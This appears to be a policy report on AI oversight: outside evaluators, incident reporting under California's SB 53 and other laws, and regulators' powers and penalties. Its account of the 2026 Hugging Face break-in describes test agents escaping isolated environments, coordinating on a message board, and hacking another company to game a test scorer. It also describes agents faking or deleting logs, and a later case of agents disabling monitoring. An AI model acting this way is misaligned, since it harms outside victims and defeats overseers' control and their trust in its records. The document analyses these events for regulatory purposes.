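Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the right to explain these limits publicly was essential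 to the agreement.

A company's right to redact an outside assessment can matter more than its lack of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. The worry is legitimate, but it applies to nearly everything an outsider would want to know about how a company speeds up its research.

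METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but cannot judge the missing evidence themselves, which matters because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access, or a regulator who received the full report, could test METR's interpretation without revealing anything to Anthropic's competitors.

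All these arrangements also depend on the companies' continued consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access, but the point about authority still holds. Bank supervisors, by contrast, get their powers from law, so a bank that dislikes their conclusions cannot remove them.

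### How checking goes wrong

#### Dependence on the client

Financial auditing has failed in this way before. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was keeping debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it controlled in practice. One Andersen partner, Carl Bass, objected to some of the accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. That November, Enron cut almost $600 million from the profits it had reported since 1997, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy. Andersen, which had approved the accounts, collapsed the following year.

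Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bars audit firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and makes independent directors, not managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. The lead partner on an audit has to change every five years. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes one of its top executives, the audit firm must wait a year before auditing that company again. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors.

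The company still pays for its own audit, and the problem remains. In about 46% of the audits that the board's staff examined in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose riskier audits to examine, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Nobody would have known about these failures if inspectors had not been able to see the auditors' files.

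Several features of Enron's audit have parallels in AI. Goodfire will advise OpenAI's researchers and also publish as one of OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks much like an ordinary contract. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work on its premises. It may screen them only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could use even those grounds to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

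An evaluator can depend on a developer for computing even when the developer pays it no fee. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of AI services that OpenAI provided free, according to an article on the *California is deciding who may verify AI* page of Senator Jerry McNerney's office. METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as the agents it was investigating. If those models share a blind spot, the investigation could have missed what the agents missed. A levy on developers could pay for computing and let the evaluator choose a model from another company.

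Personal ties are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants.

Earlier versions of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing anyone who had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version only bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job right after the audit, having known throughout that a harsh report might hurt their chances. The general rule on conflicts of interest might catch an obvious case, but a fixed waiting period is easier to enforce.

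#### Too few qualified people

Strict rules on independence shrink an already small pool of qualified evaluators. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, partly because few organisations could do the job. If a law required a resident team of six at each of ten developers, it would take 60 specialists able to find what the companies' own engineers had missed and willing to turn down the companies' salaries. Replacing each team every two years would require still more specialists.

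Registering auditors can show clients who they are and let the public report misconduct, but it will not increase the number who can recognise a model that is hiding its ability. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Policy drafters can cope with a shortage of auditors by requiring audits of only the few largest developers at first, and funding training before extending the requirement to others.

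#### Narrow scope

An honest and expert checker can still give false comfort by examining too little. METR's first OpenAI assessment, for example, covers a single reinforcement learning run, so a good result would provide no evidence about the next one. SB 813 similarly limits a covered audit to assessing the internal controls and processes that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore correctly find that a company has good procedures for following its framework, even if the framework is poor.

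Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising independent checking around a company's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This gives evaluators something definite to test, and it suits a law that requires safety cases. But the company chooses what to claim, so evaluators also need the right to raise dangers that the company left out.

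Auditors should state in their reports what they did not examine. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. A law could require the same statement at the front of every audit, where a journalist or customer would see it before the findings.

#### Certificates that protect the company

A certificate can also make it harder for people harmed by a model to win in court. An earlier version of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI systems, and would have created a legal presumption that might have protected developers in lawsuits over certified models (LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*). A victim would then have had to overcome that presumption, even if the developer had chosen and paid the certifier.

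The enacted law is more careful, because it makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A court can therefore consider the audit without treating it as a complete defence. But the provision applies whether or not the company passed the audit, and it does not require the company to produce the full report. A developer still has a reason to buy the narrowest audit from the most lenient auditor, in case it needs evidence to show a jury. Drafters elsewhere could remove much of that advantage by making an audit admissible only with its complete findings and the terms on which the developer hired the auditor.

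## Reporting incidents and responding to them

Even good outside evaluators will miss some failures, so the state also needs developers to tell it when something goes wrong. A law on incident reporting has to define which events count and set a deadline that leaves officials time to act. The reports should go to an office that can understand and act on them. Developers will write more frankly if rivals cannot read the reports, but other developers still need to learn enough about each incident to avoid repeating it. Employees need protection so that they can report incidents their company does not.

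California's SB 53 nominally covers all of this. But in the law's first year, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it.

### The rules in California and elsewhere

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four kinds of critical safety incident in its analysis of SB 53:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
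- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the last of these covers near misses. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but legislators responded to opponents by limiting some categories to events that actually cause harm.

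A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond, such as the police. The report to the office includes the date, a short description in plain language, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The developer can amend the report later. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. The state's public records act does not apply to developers' reports.

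SB 53 also protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers them when they report a concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

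| Jurisdiction | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | The state's AI oversight office |
| European Union | "Without undue delay" under the AI Act. The code of practice allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | AI Office |

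New York's and Illinois's duties begin on 1 January 2027, so only California and the EU had rules in force when the break-in happened.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to its technical report, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the models as agents in test environments that were supposed to be isolated. Most of the later activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

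The agents could install software through an internal service, but OpenAI did not intend them to reach the internet or one another. They found ways to do both, and used the service as a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

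Many of these agents had been given tasks that faults in the test made impossible. They looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. The agents gained nothing from the attack because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most already had the answer they needed, and the scorer did not make the extra check they were trying to beat.

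At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reached the internet and exchanged messages | An internal team saw both |
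| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to the hacking test and the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of the software service | Staff repaired the service, but the leaders in charge did not grasp the importance of the message board; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody had yet detected the attack |
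| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | Staff linked their agents to the breach and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly | |

OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. How it found out is in dispute. Its report describes an internal alert on 19 July and a call to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

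METR's investigation cannot settle this because OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it is still an open question what OpenAI knew and when. Compulsory reports would have given the state a dated record.

### Was the break-in reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. He was plainly right about three of the four categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion.

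It is harder to tell whether the incident falls under the law's category on deception. METR found that agents had researched how to fake or delete records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful, small-scale fakery. The law excludes deception only in evaluations designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to fool a test scorer rather than its safety monitoring, and that doctored test records do not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Engineers may have to apply the rule within days, so its wording should not be this ambiguous.

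If the law had clearly covered the event, OpenAI would have had to report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, and at least four dates could count as the date of discovery. For comparison, the table also shows the deadlines under New York's 72-hour limit.

| If discovery was on | California's deadline | New York's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, about when a team saw agents on the internet | 10 June | 29 May |
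| 27 June, the first alert | 12 July | 30 June |
| 5 July, the second alert | 20 July | 8 July |
| 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection | 4 August | 23 July |

The attack began on 11 July. A report due on 10 June would have given the state a month's warning, but one due on 12 July could have arrived while the agents were still inside Hugging Face. The choice of starting date moves California's deadline by 55 days, while the two states' time limits differ by only 12. Drafters should therefore define when an incident counts as discovered. One option is to start the time limit when anyone responsible for safety or security has good reason to suspect an incident, even if senior managers don't yet know about it.

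#### What the state could have done

An early report would not have given California much power. The Office of Emergency Services must review it and may pass it to other parts of government. SB 53 does not let the office inspect the developer or order it to suspend a test, and the state still has no emergency shutdown power. The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if a large developer fails to report, as the law firm O'Melveny notes, but only after the event.

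Officials could still have asked OpenAI why tests were continuing after agents had reached the internet, but they would have needed someone on staff who understood why a message board between agents was alarming. OpenAI's own incident leaders did not see its importance on 5 July, so a state office working from a one-paragraph report might easily have missed it too.

#### What an employee could have done

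Someone on the internal team that saw the agents online in late May might have wanted to warn the state. Under SB 53, a security specialist would probably have counted as a covered employee, but a researcher who only trained models might not have. Contractors would not have counted, because legislators removed them from the bill.

The employee would also have needed reasonable cause to believe that the agents posed a catastrophic risk. Citing the company's silence would not have helped, because staying silent about an event that isn't reportable doesn't violate the act. California's older labour law protects employees more widely, but only when they report a breach of law, so it has the same limitation. Anyone can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 does not name that office among the recipients of protected disclosures.

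A drafter could close these gaps by protecting any worker, including a contractor, who in good faith reports a loss of control to the office that handles incidents. The protection should apply even if the event turns out not to meet the legal definition.

### Adding loss of control to the definition

By September, the break-in was one of several known incidents. Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their models got into other organisations' systems, and that Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. In an order signed on 18 September, the Governor of California asked for advice on expanding the definition to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", specifically those that large developers had recently reported.

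The case for the change is that SB 53 mostly requires reports only after someone has been hurt, although the law was meant to give officials evidence about dangers before a disaster. An escape that harms no one provides that kind of evidence. Before the order, a spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services objected that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The objection is fair, but a definition can distinguish an agent that breaks into another company from an employee who falls for a phishing email.

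The harder task is to say when a developer has lost control. Developers see agents take forbidden shortcuts all the time, and most of these are trivial, such as looking up an answer on a public website. A workable definition could cover an agent that does any of the following without authorisation:

- enters a system belonging to someone outside the company;
- leaves an environment that the developer meant to isolate;
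- disables or deceives the developer's monitoring.

The last item would remove doubt about whether a more recent case had to be reported. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations would not apply, because the agents were doing ordinary work. Yet under the current definition OpenAI would have to report the problem only if it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI is the first to judge whether it did.

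The EU's uncertain coverage of in-house models also affects reporting. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty may not cover the research model behind most of the attack, because that model was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, may have been on the market. If so, the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, would have required a report by about 25 July, five days after OpenAI learned that its models were involved. It would make little sense for the duty to depend on which of the two models was on the market. A drafter can avoid this by requiring developers to report incidents involving any frontier model they run.

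### What California's lawsuit alleges

With no incident report to work from, state officials used their general legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, ten weeks after the company's public disclosure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a separate demand for information by 15 states.

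Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit relies on two general California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares.

The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, and to impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

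According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has refused to give details of the rest and has answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

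No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

Whoever wins, the dispute illustrates why a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a reporting duty. Four months after the break-in, the state knew roughly how many incidents had occurred at one company, but not what had happened in most of them. It had no comparable figure for any other developer.

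### Too many reports

A wider definition would bring in more reports, and officials could miss an urgent one among dozens of minor ones. But the Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote recommends that the state make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The workload looks manageable if reportable incidents are defined sensibly. If five developers each reported 100 losses of control a year and an analyst spent two days on each, the work would take 1,000 days a year, or about five full-time analysts. If developers had to report every forbidden shortcut, a single training run could produce thousands of reports, more than any office could read.

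The law can also set different deadlines for different events. A developer would have to file a report within a day or two if an agent entered an outside company's system or disabled monitoring. If the developer contained an escape at once, an entry in a quarterly log might be enough. The log would have been useful in this case, because the events of late May looked minor at the time and mattered mainly as the start of a pattern. Drafters should also let a company treat linked actions as one incident, so that an attack by 700 agents does not require 700 reports.

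### Reasons to look less closely

Underreporting is the more serious danger, because a developer can legally report fewer incidents by monitoring its models less. California's reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, and a company that does not monitor its agents discovers very few. If two developers each have 100 incidents a year, and one monitors 90% of its agents' activity while the other monitors 10%, the first might report 90 incidents and the second ten. A legislator who compared those totals would wrongly conclude that the second developer was nine times safer.

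When OpenAI disclosed the break-in, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted to a failure of containment. Google DeepMind, xAI and others had not reported one, but that was no evidence that they had avoided one. A duty to report incidents therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor for them. Each report or log could state what share of agent activity the company monitored, and the reporting deadline could start when a reasonably careful developer would have noticed the incident.

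Fear of punishment also discourages candour. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents and monitoring, so a company reading it might decide to publish less. Similarly, METR admits that its staff worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced their judgement when drafting, editing and redacting the report. METR still stands by its conclusions.

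Aviation's reporting system is a partial model for AI. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses for the Federal Aviation Administration, which enforces the rules. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a prompt, complete report of a contained incident, and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The law should not protect a developer from claims by outsiders such as Hugging Face, because victims would then have to bear their own losses so that the state could get information.

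### Sharing the lessons

The state has to turn incident reports into information other developers can use. The yearly reports that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027 will help only a little, because they have to be anonymous and aggregated. There are so few frontier developers that a report detailed enough to help an engineer would often identify the company. A yearly schedule is also too slow for a software flaw that agents elsewhere could exploit the same week. OpenAI told the maker of its software service about one flaw on 6 July, a day after responders found the damage. A law could require that kind of warning whenever an incident exposes a weakness in a product that others use.

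Understanding why the agents behaved as they did takes longer. After the break-in, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search training data for similar behaviour. In some cases they would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A developer that learned only about the software flaw could fix it and still be training its models to look for others.

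The United States separates the investigation of aviation accidents from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. An equivalent body for AI could publish what went wrong without deciding who should pay, while the Attorney General pursued the company with his own evidence. The body would need a legal right of entry so that, unlike METR, it did not depend on an invitation.

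## Giving a regulator the power to enforce and revise the rules

California's Office of Emergency Services can receive an incident report, but it cannot inspect the company that sent it or test the model involved. Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test models, but it can test only those that developers choose to share. A safety law needs an authority that can inspect companies and test their models without needing their consent, with enough staff to use these powers and a lawful way to change rules that stop working.

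### Who can test and who can compel

| Body | Can it test models? | Can it compel developers? | Staff | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, with outside experts if needed | Yes: documents, access, changes, withdrawal and fines | 145, including 38 on safety and 34 on compliance | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
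| US centre for AI testing (CAISSI) | Yes | No | A small team with an acting head | $10 million a year |
| California's agencies | No | The Attorney General can issue subpoenas and sue | Spread across several agencies | Spread across several agencies |

Only the EU AI Office can both enforce and revise the rules. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how enforcement can escalate. The Office can first demand documents, then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, whose access can extend to source code, and finally order changes or a withdrawal. A developer can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This could address the danger sooner than a long dispute over a fine, but outsiders can judge the agreement only if the Commission publishes it.

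The Office has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that half of its 145 staff work outside the safety and compliance teams. If ten developers needed close attention, those two teams could assign about seven people to each, leaving nobody for the smaller providers. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

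The European Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most staff in the AI Office's safety unit have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and not to wait for a major incident.

The British institute, AISI, is richer but has less authority. It lists priority access to public computing among its resources. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a model before release or hear about an incident. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the developer disagrees, the developer decides what to do.

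If the institute became a regulator, engineers may speak less freely to its staff because it could fine their employer. Parliament could instead leave testing with the institute and give a separate regulator the power to require access on the institute's behalf.

The American centre has become weaker since companies began asking for its help. In the autumn of 2026, the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, officials fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The centre has stopped publishing its test results.

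The White House has also built closer ties with the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials there. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political advisers will soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while supporters think closer ties could bring it more attention and money. Without published results, outsiders have little basis for judging an action such as June's export order against Anthropic.

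A bill from Representative Obernolte would write the centre into law and authorise its funding. The House Science Committee approved it in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, but it might not protect the director from dismissal, because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield agency heads. A legal duty to publish test results by a fixed date, with sensitive details in a classified annex, would be harder to evade quietly.

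California divides the work among the Attorney General and three agencies, and none of them has a standing right to examine a model.

### What a regulator would cost

A proposed ballot measure would create a much stronger body, the California AI Safety Commission. Its seven members would certify each frontier company's protection plan every year, investigate and audit companies, and issue emergency orders. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) estimated that the commission would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The office could not be more precise because it did not know how many companies the measure would cover or how the commission would use its powers.

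Estimates for the federal centre suggest that the lower end of that range would not buy much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, calculated that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic evaluations and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned to it. In FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Obernolte put the need at close to $100 million. According to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), the administration's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, roughly IFP's estimate for basic evaluations. All these figures are for a body that tests and advises, whereas a regulator would also need investigators and lawyers.

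IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary and other expenses, so $40 million would pay for about 114. It sets aside about 8% more for computing, or a little over $3 million. That would cover about eight investigations like METR's $400,000 analysis of the Hugging Face break-in. A regulator that expects to examine thousands of agents' transcripts should budget more for computing than IFP did.

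The ballot measure would make the industry fund the commission through registration fees and a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of each company's revenue from California. At the maximum rate, raising $40 million from the charge alone would require the covered companies to have $8 billion in combined California revenue. Because the charge would be set by law, the commission would avoid the yearly budget fights that have kept the federal centre small, and a company could not withhold payment after a harsh decision.

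The measure would also put civil penalties into the fund that pays for the commission, which would give the commission a financial incentive to impose fines. Drafters could remove that incentive by sending the money to the state's general budget.

### Penalties large enough to matter

Penalties under SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The €15 million alternative matters for a developer with investors but little revenue, since 3% of its turnover would be a small penalty. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but Article 101 of the AI Act lists both refusals among the breaches that carry the 3% maximum.

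The table applies these limits to a hypothetical company with $50 billion in revenue, a tenth of it from California.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | $30 million for one 30-day violation | 0.06% |
| California AI Safety Commission (proposed) | 20% of revenue from California | $1 billion | 2% |
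| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% |

The company earns $1 million, California's maximum fine for one violation, in about ten minutes. It earns $1.5 billion, the most the EU could fine it, in 11 days. California's Attorney General would have to prove 1,500 violations to match a single maximum fine from the EU.

Suppose the company could make an extra $100 million by skipping a required assessment and releasing a model a month early. Under SB 53, it would still profit even if it were certain to pay the penalty for one violation. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh the gain if the company thought its chance of paying it was more than about 7%.

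That chance depends on whether officials are willing and able to act. Curl and Rozenshtein list the certainty and severity of penalties as factors to weigh against each other. An 80% chance of a $150 million fine costs the company $120 million on average, more than it gains by skipping the assessment, while a 5% chance of a $1.5 billion fine costs it only $75 million. Funding investigators can therefore deter companies more than raising the maximum fine.

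The EU's record with online platforms suggests that fines come slowly. The Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and the Commission opened a case against X within months, but it didn't issue its first fine under the law until December 2025. Large fines on American companies can also strain relations with the United States. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences, according to Soares.

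The California ballot measure would also penalise individuals. Certain executives could owe up to $1 million for a knowing violation, and wilful offences could bring two to six years in prison, which an executive cannot treat as a business expense. But because these penalties depend on what a person knew, executives would have a reason to avoid learning about dangers unless the law also required the company to look for them and record what it found.

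### What lawsuits add

A lawsuit can compensate victims, unlike a fine paid to the state, and it doesn't depend on a well-funded regulator. It can also cover dangers that the drafters of the rules failed to foresee, because a court can ask whether the developer took reasonable care. A developer that followed a weak safety framework might still lose. The pre-trial exchange of evidence can reveal internal documents that no reporting rule required the developer to disclose.

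A revised EU directive on defective products will soon give European victims a stronger claim. It covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would need another legal basis.

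Proving what caused the harm will still be hard in many cases of misuse. If a criminal plans an attack with help from three chatbots and a textbook, a court may be unable to say which of them made it possible. A developer that publishes its model's weights can also argue that someone else removed the safeguards.

Liability deters the largest disasters least, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1% yearly risk of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm to the public is $10 billion a year. The developer can lose only its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million a year. Liability would therefore give it a financial reason to spend at most $200 million a year to prevent an expected loss 50 times as large.

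The United States has dealt with this problem for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, and all operators contribute to a shared pool if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together the two layers provide about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to watch one another's safety practices, but it would fall far short of $1,000 billion. The nuclear law also caps the industry's liability, so the public bears much of the remaining cost. Compulsory insurance would therefore have to accompany safety duties and shutdown powers, not replace them.

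### Building revision into the law

Planned adaptation means writing into a law the dates, triggers and powers for revising it. Existing laws do this in several ways, each of which can make the rules unstable or let someone weaken them without much notice.

The most limited version of this power is a scheduled review. SB 53, for example, requires California's Department of Technology to finish reviewing the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. The department's recommendation has no effect until the legislature passes a bill, so nobody can weaken the law quietly, but an outdated threshold could stay in place for years. Legislators could reduce that risk by committing to vote on the recommendation within a fixed time.

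An expiry date forces a decision, but it favours opponents of the rule, who only have to block renewal. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November for less than three months. Roll Call reports that objections to a federal cybersecurity agency helped delay a long renewal, although few people disputed the value of sharing information. Expiry dates therefore suit emergency orders and unusual restrictions but not incident reporting, because a lapse would interrupt the evidence legislators need to decide on renewal.

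Agencies can move faster if the law lets them change a numerical threshold themselves. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission can amend the 10^25 computation threshold. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period either can extend by another three. This is quick enough for AI, but a change that weakens the law could be mistaken for a technical update. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from every model between the old and new thresholds, such as the smaller model in the earlier example. Before such a change takes effect, an agency should have to publish a list of the models that would leave the law's scope, along with their results on hazard tests.

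The most automatic way to update duties is to tie them to a measurement. The EU comes close with its capability standard, although officials still have to designate a model that falls below the computation threshold before the duties apply. The US Clean Air Act leaves less to discretion. If an area misses its deadline for meeting the national ozone limit, the law generally moves it into a higher class with stricter duties. However, states can ask the Environmental Protection Agency to ignore readings distorted by exceptional events such as wildfires. Some of those requests are justified, but each excluded reading can help an area avoid the stricter class.

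A capability trigger would face the same pressure, because developers would argue that a bad result came from a faulty test. Public rulings on these disputes would make it harder to weaken the trigger quietly. Stricter duties could also start and stop for a model near the limit with each new version of the test. One remedy is to use two limits, so that, for example, the duties start when a model scores 60 on a hazard test and end only after it scores below 50 twice.

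### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

Congress has not settled the question of preemption, partly because of disagreement over whether federal rules should be a floor that states can exceed or a ceiling that they can't.

A federal ceiling spares companies from following conflicting state rules. The benefit is small so far, because California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions. It would grow if states began to set their own safety limits or issue shutdown orders. A model has users across the country, so one state's shutdown order could affect hospitals in the other 49.

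A federal floor, which leaves stricter state laws in force, protects the public if the federal regulator is weak or politically constrained. That is a serious possibility, because the national testing centre is short of money and no longer publishes. Federal privacy rules for medical records set such a floor.

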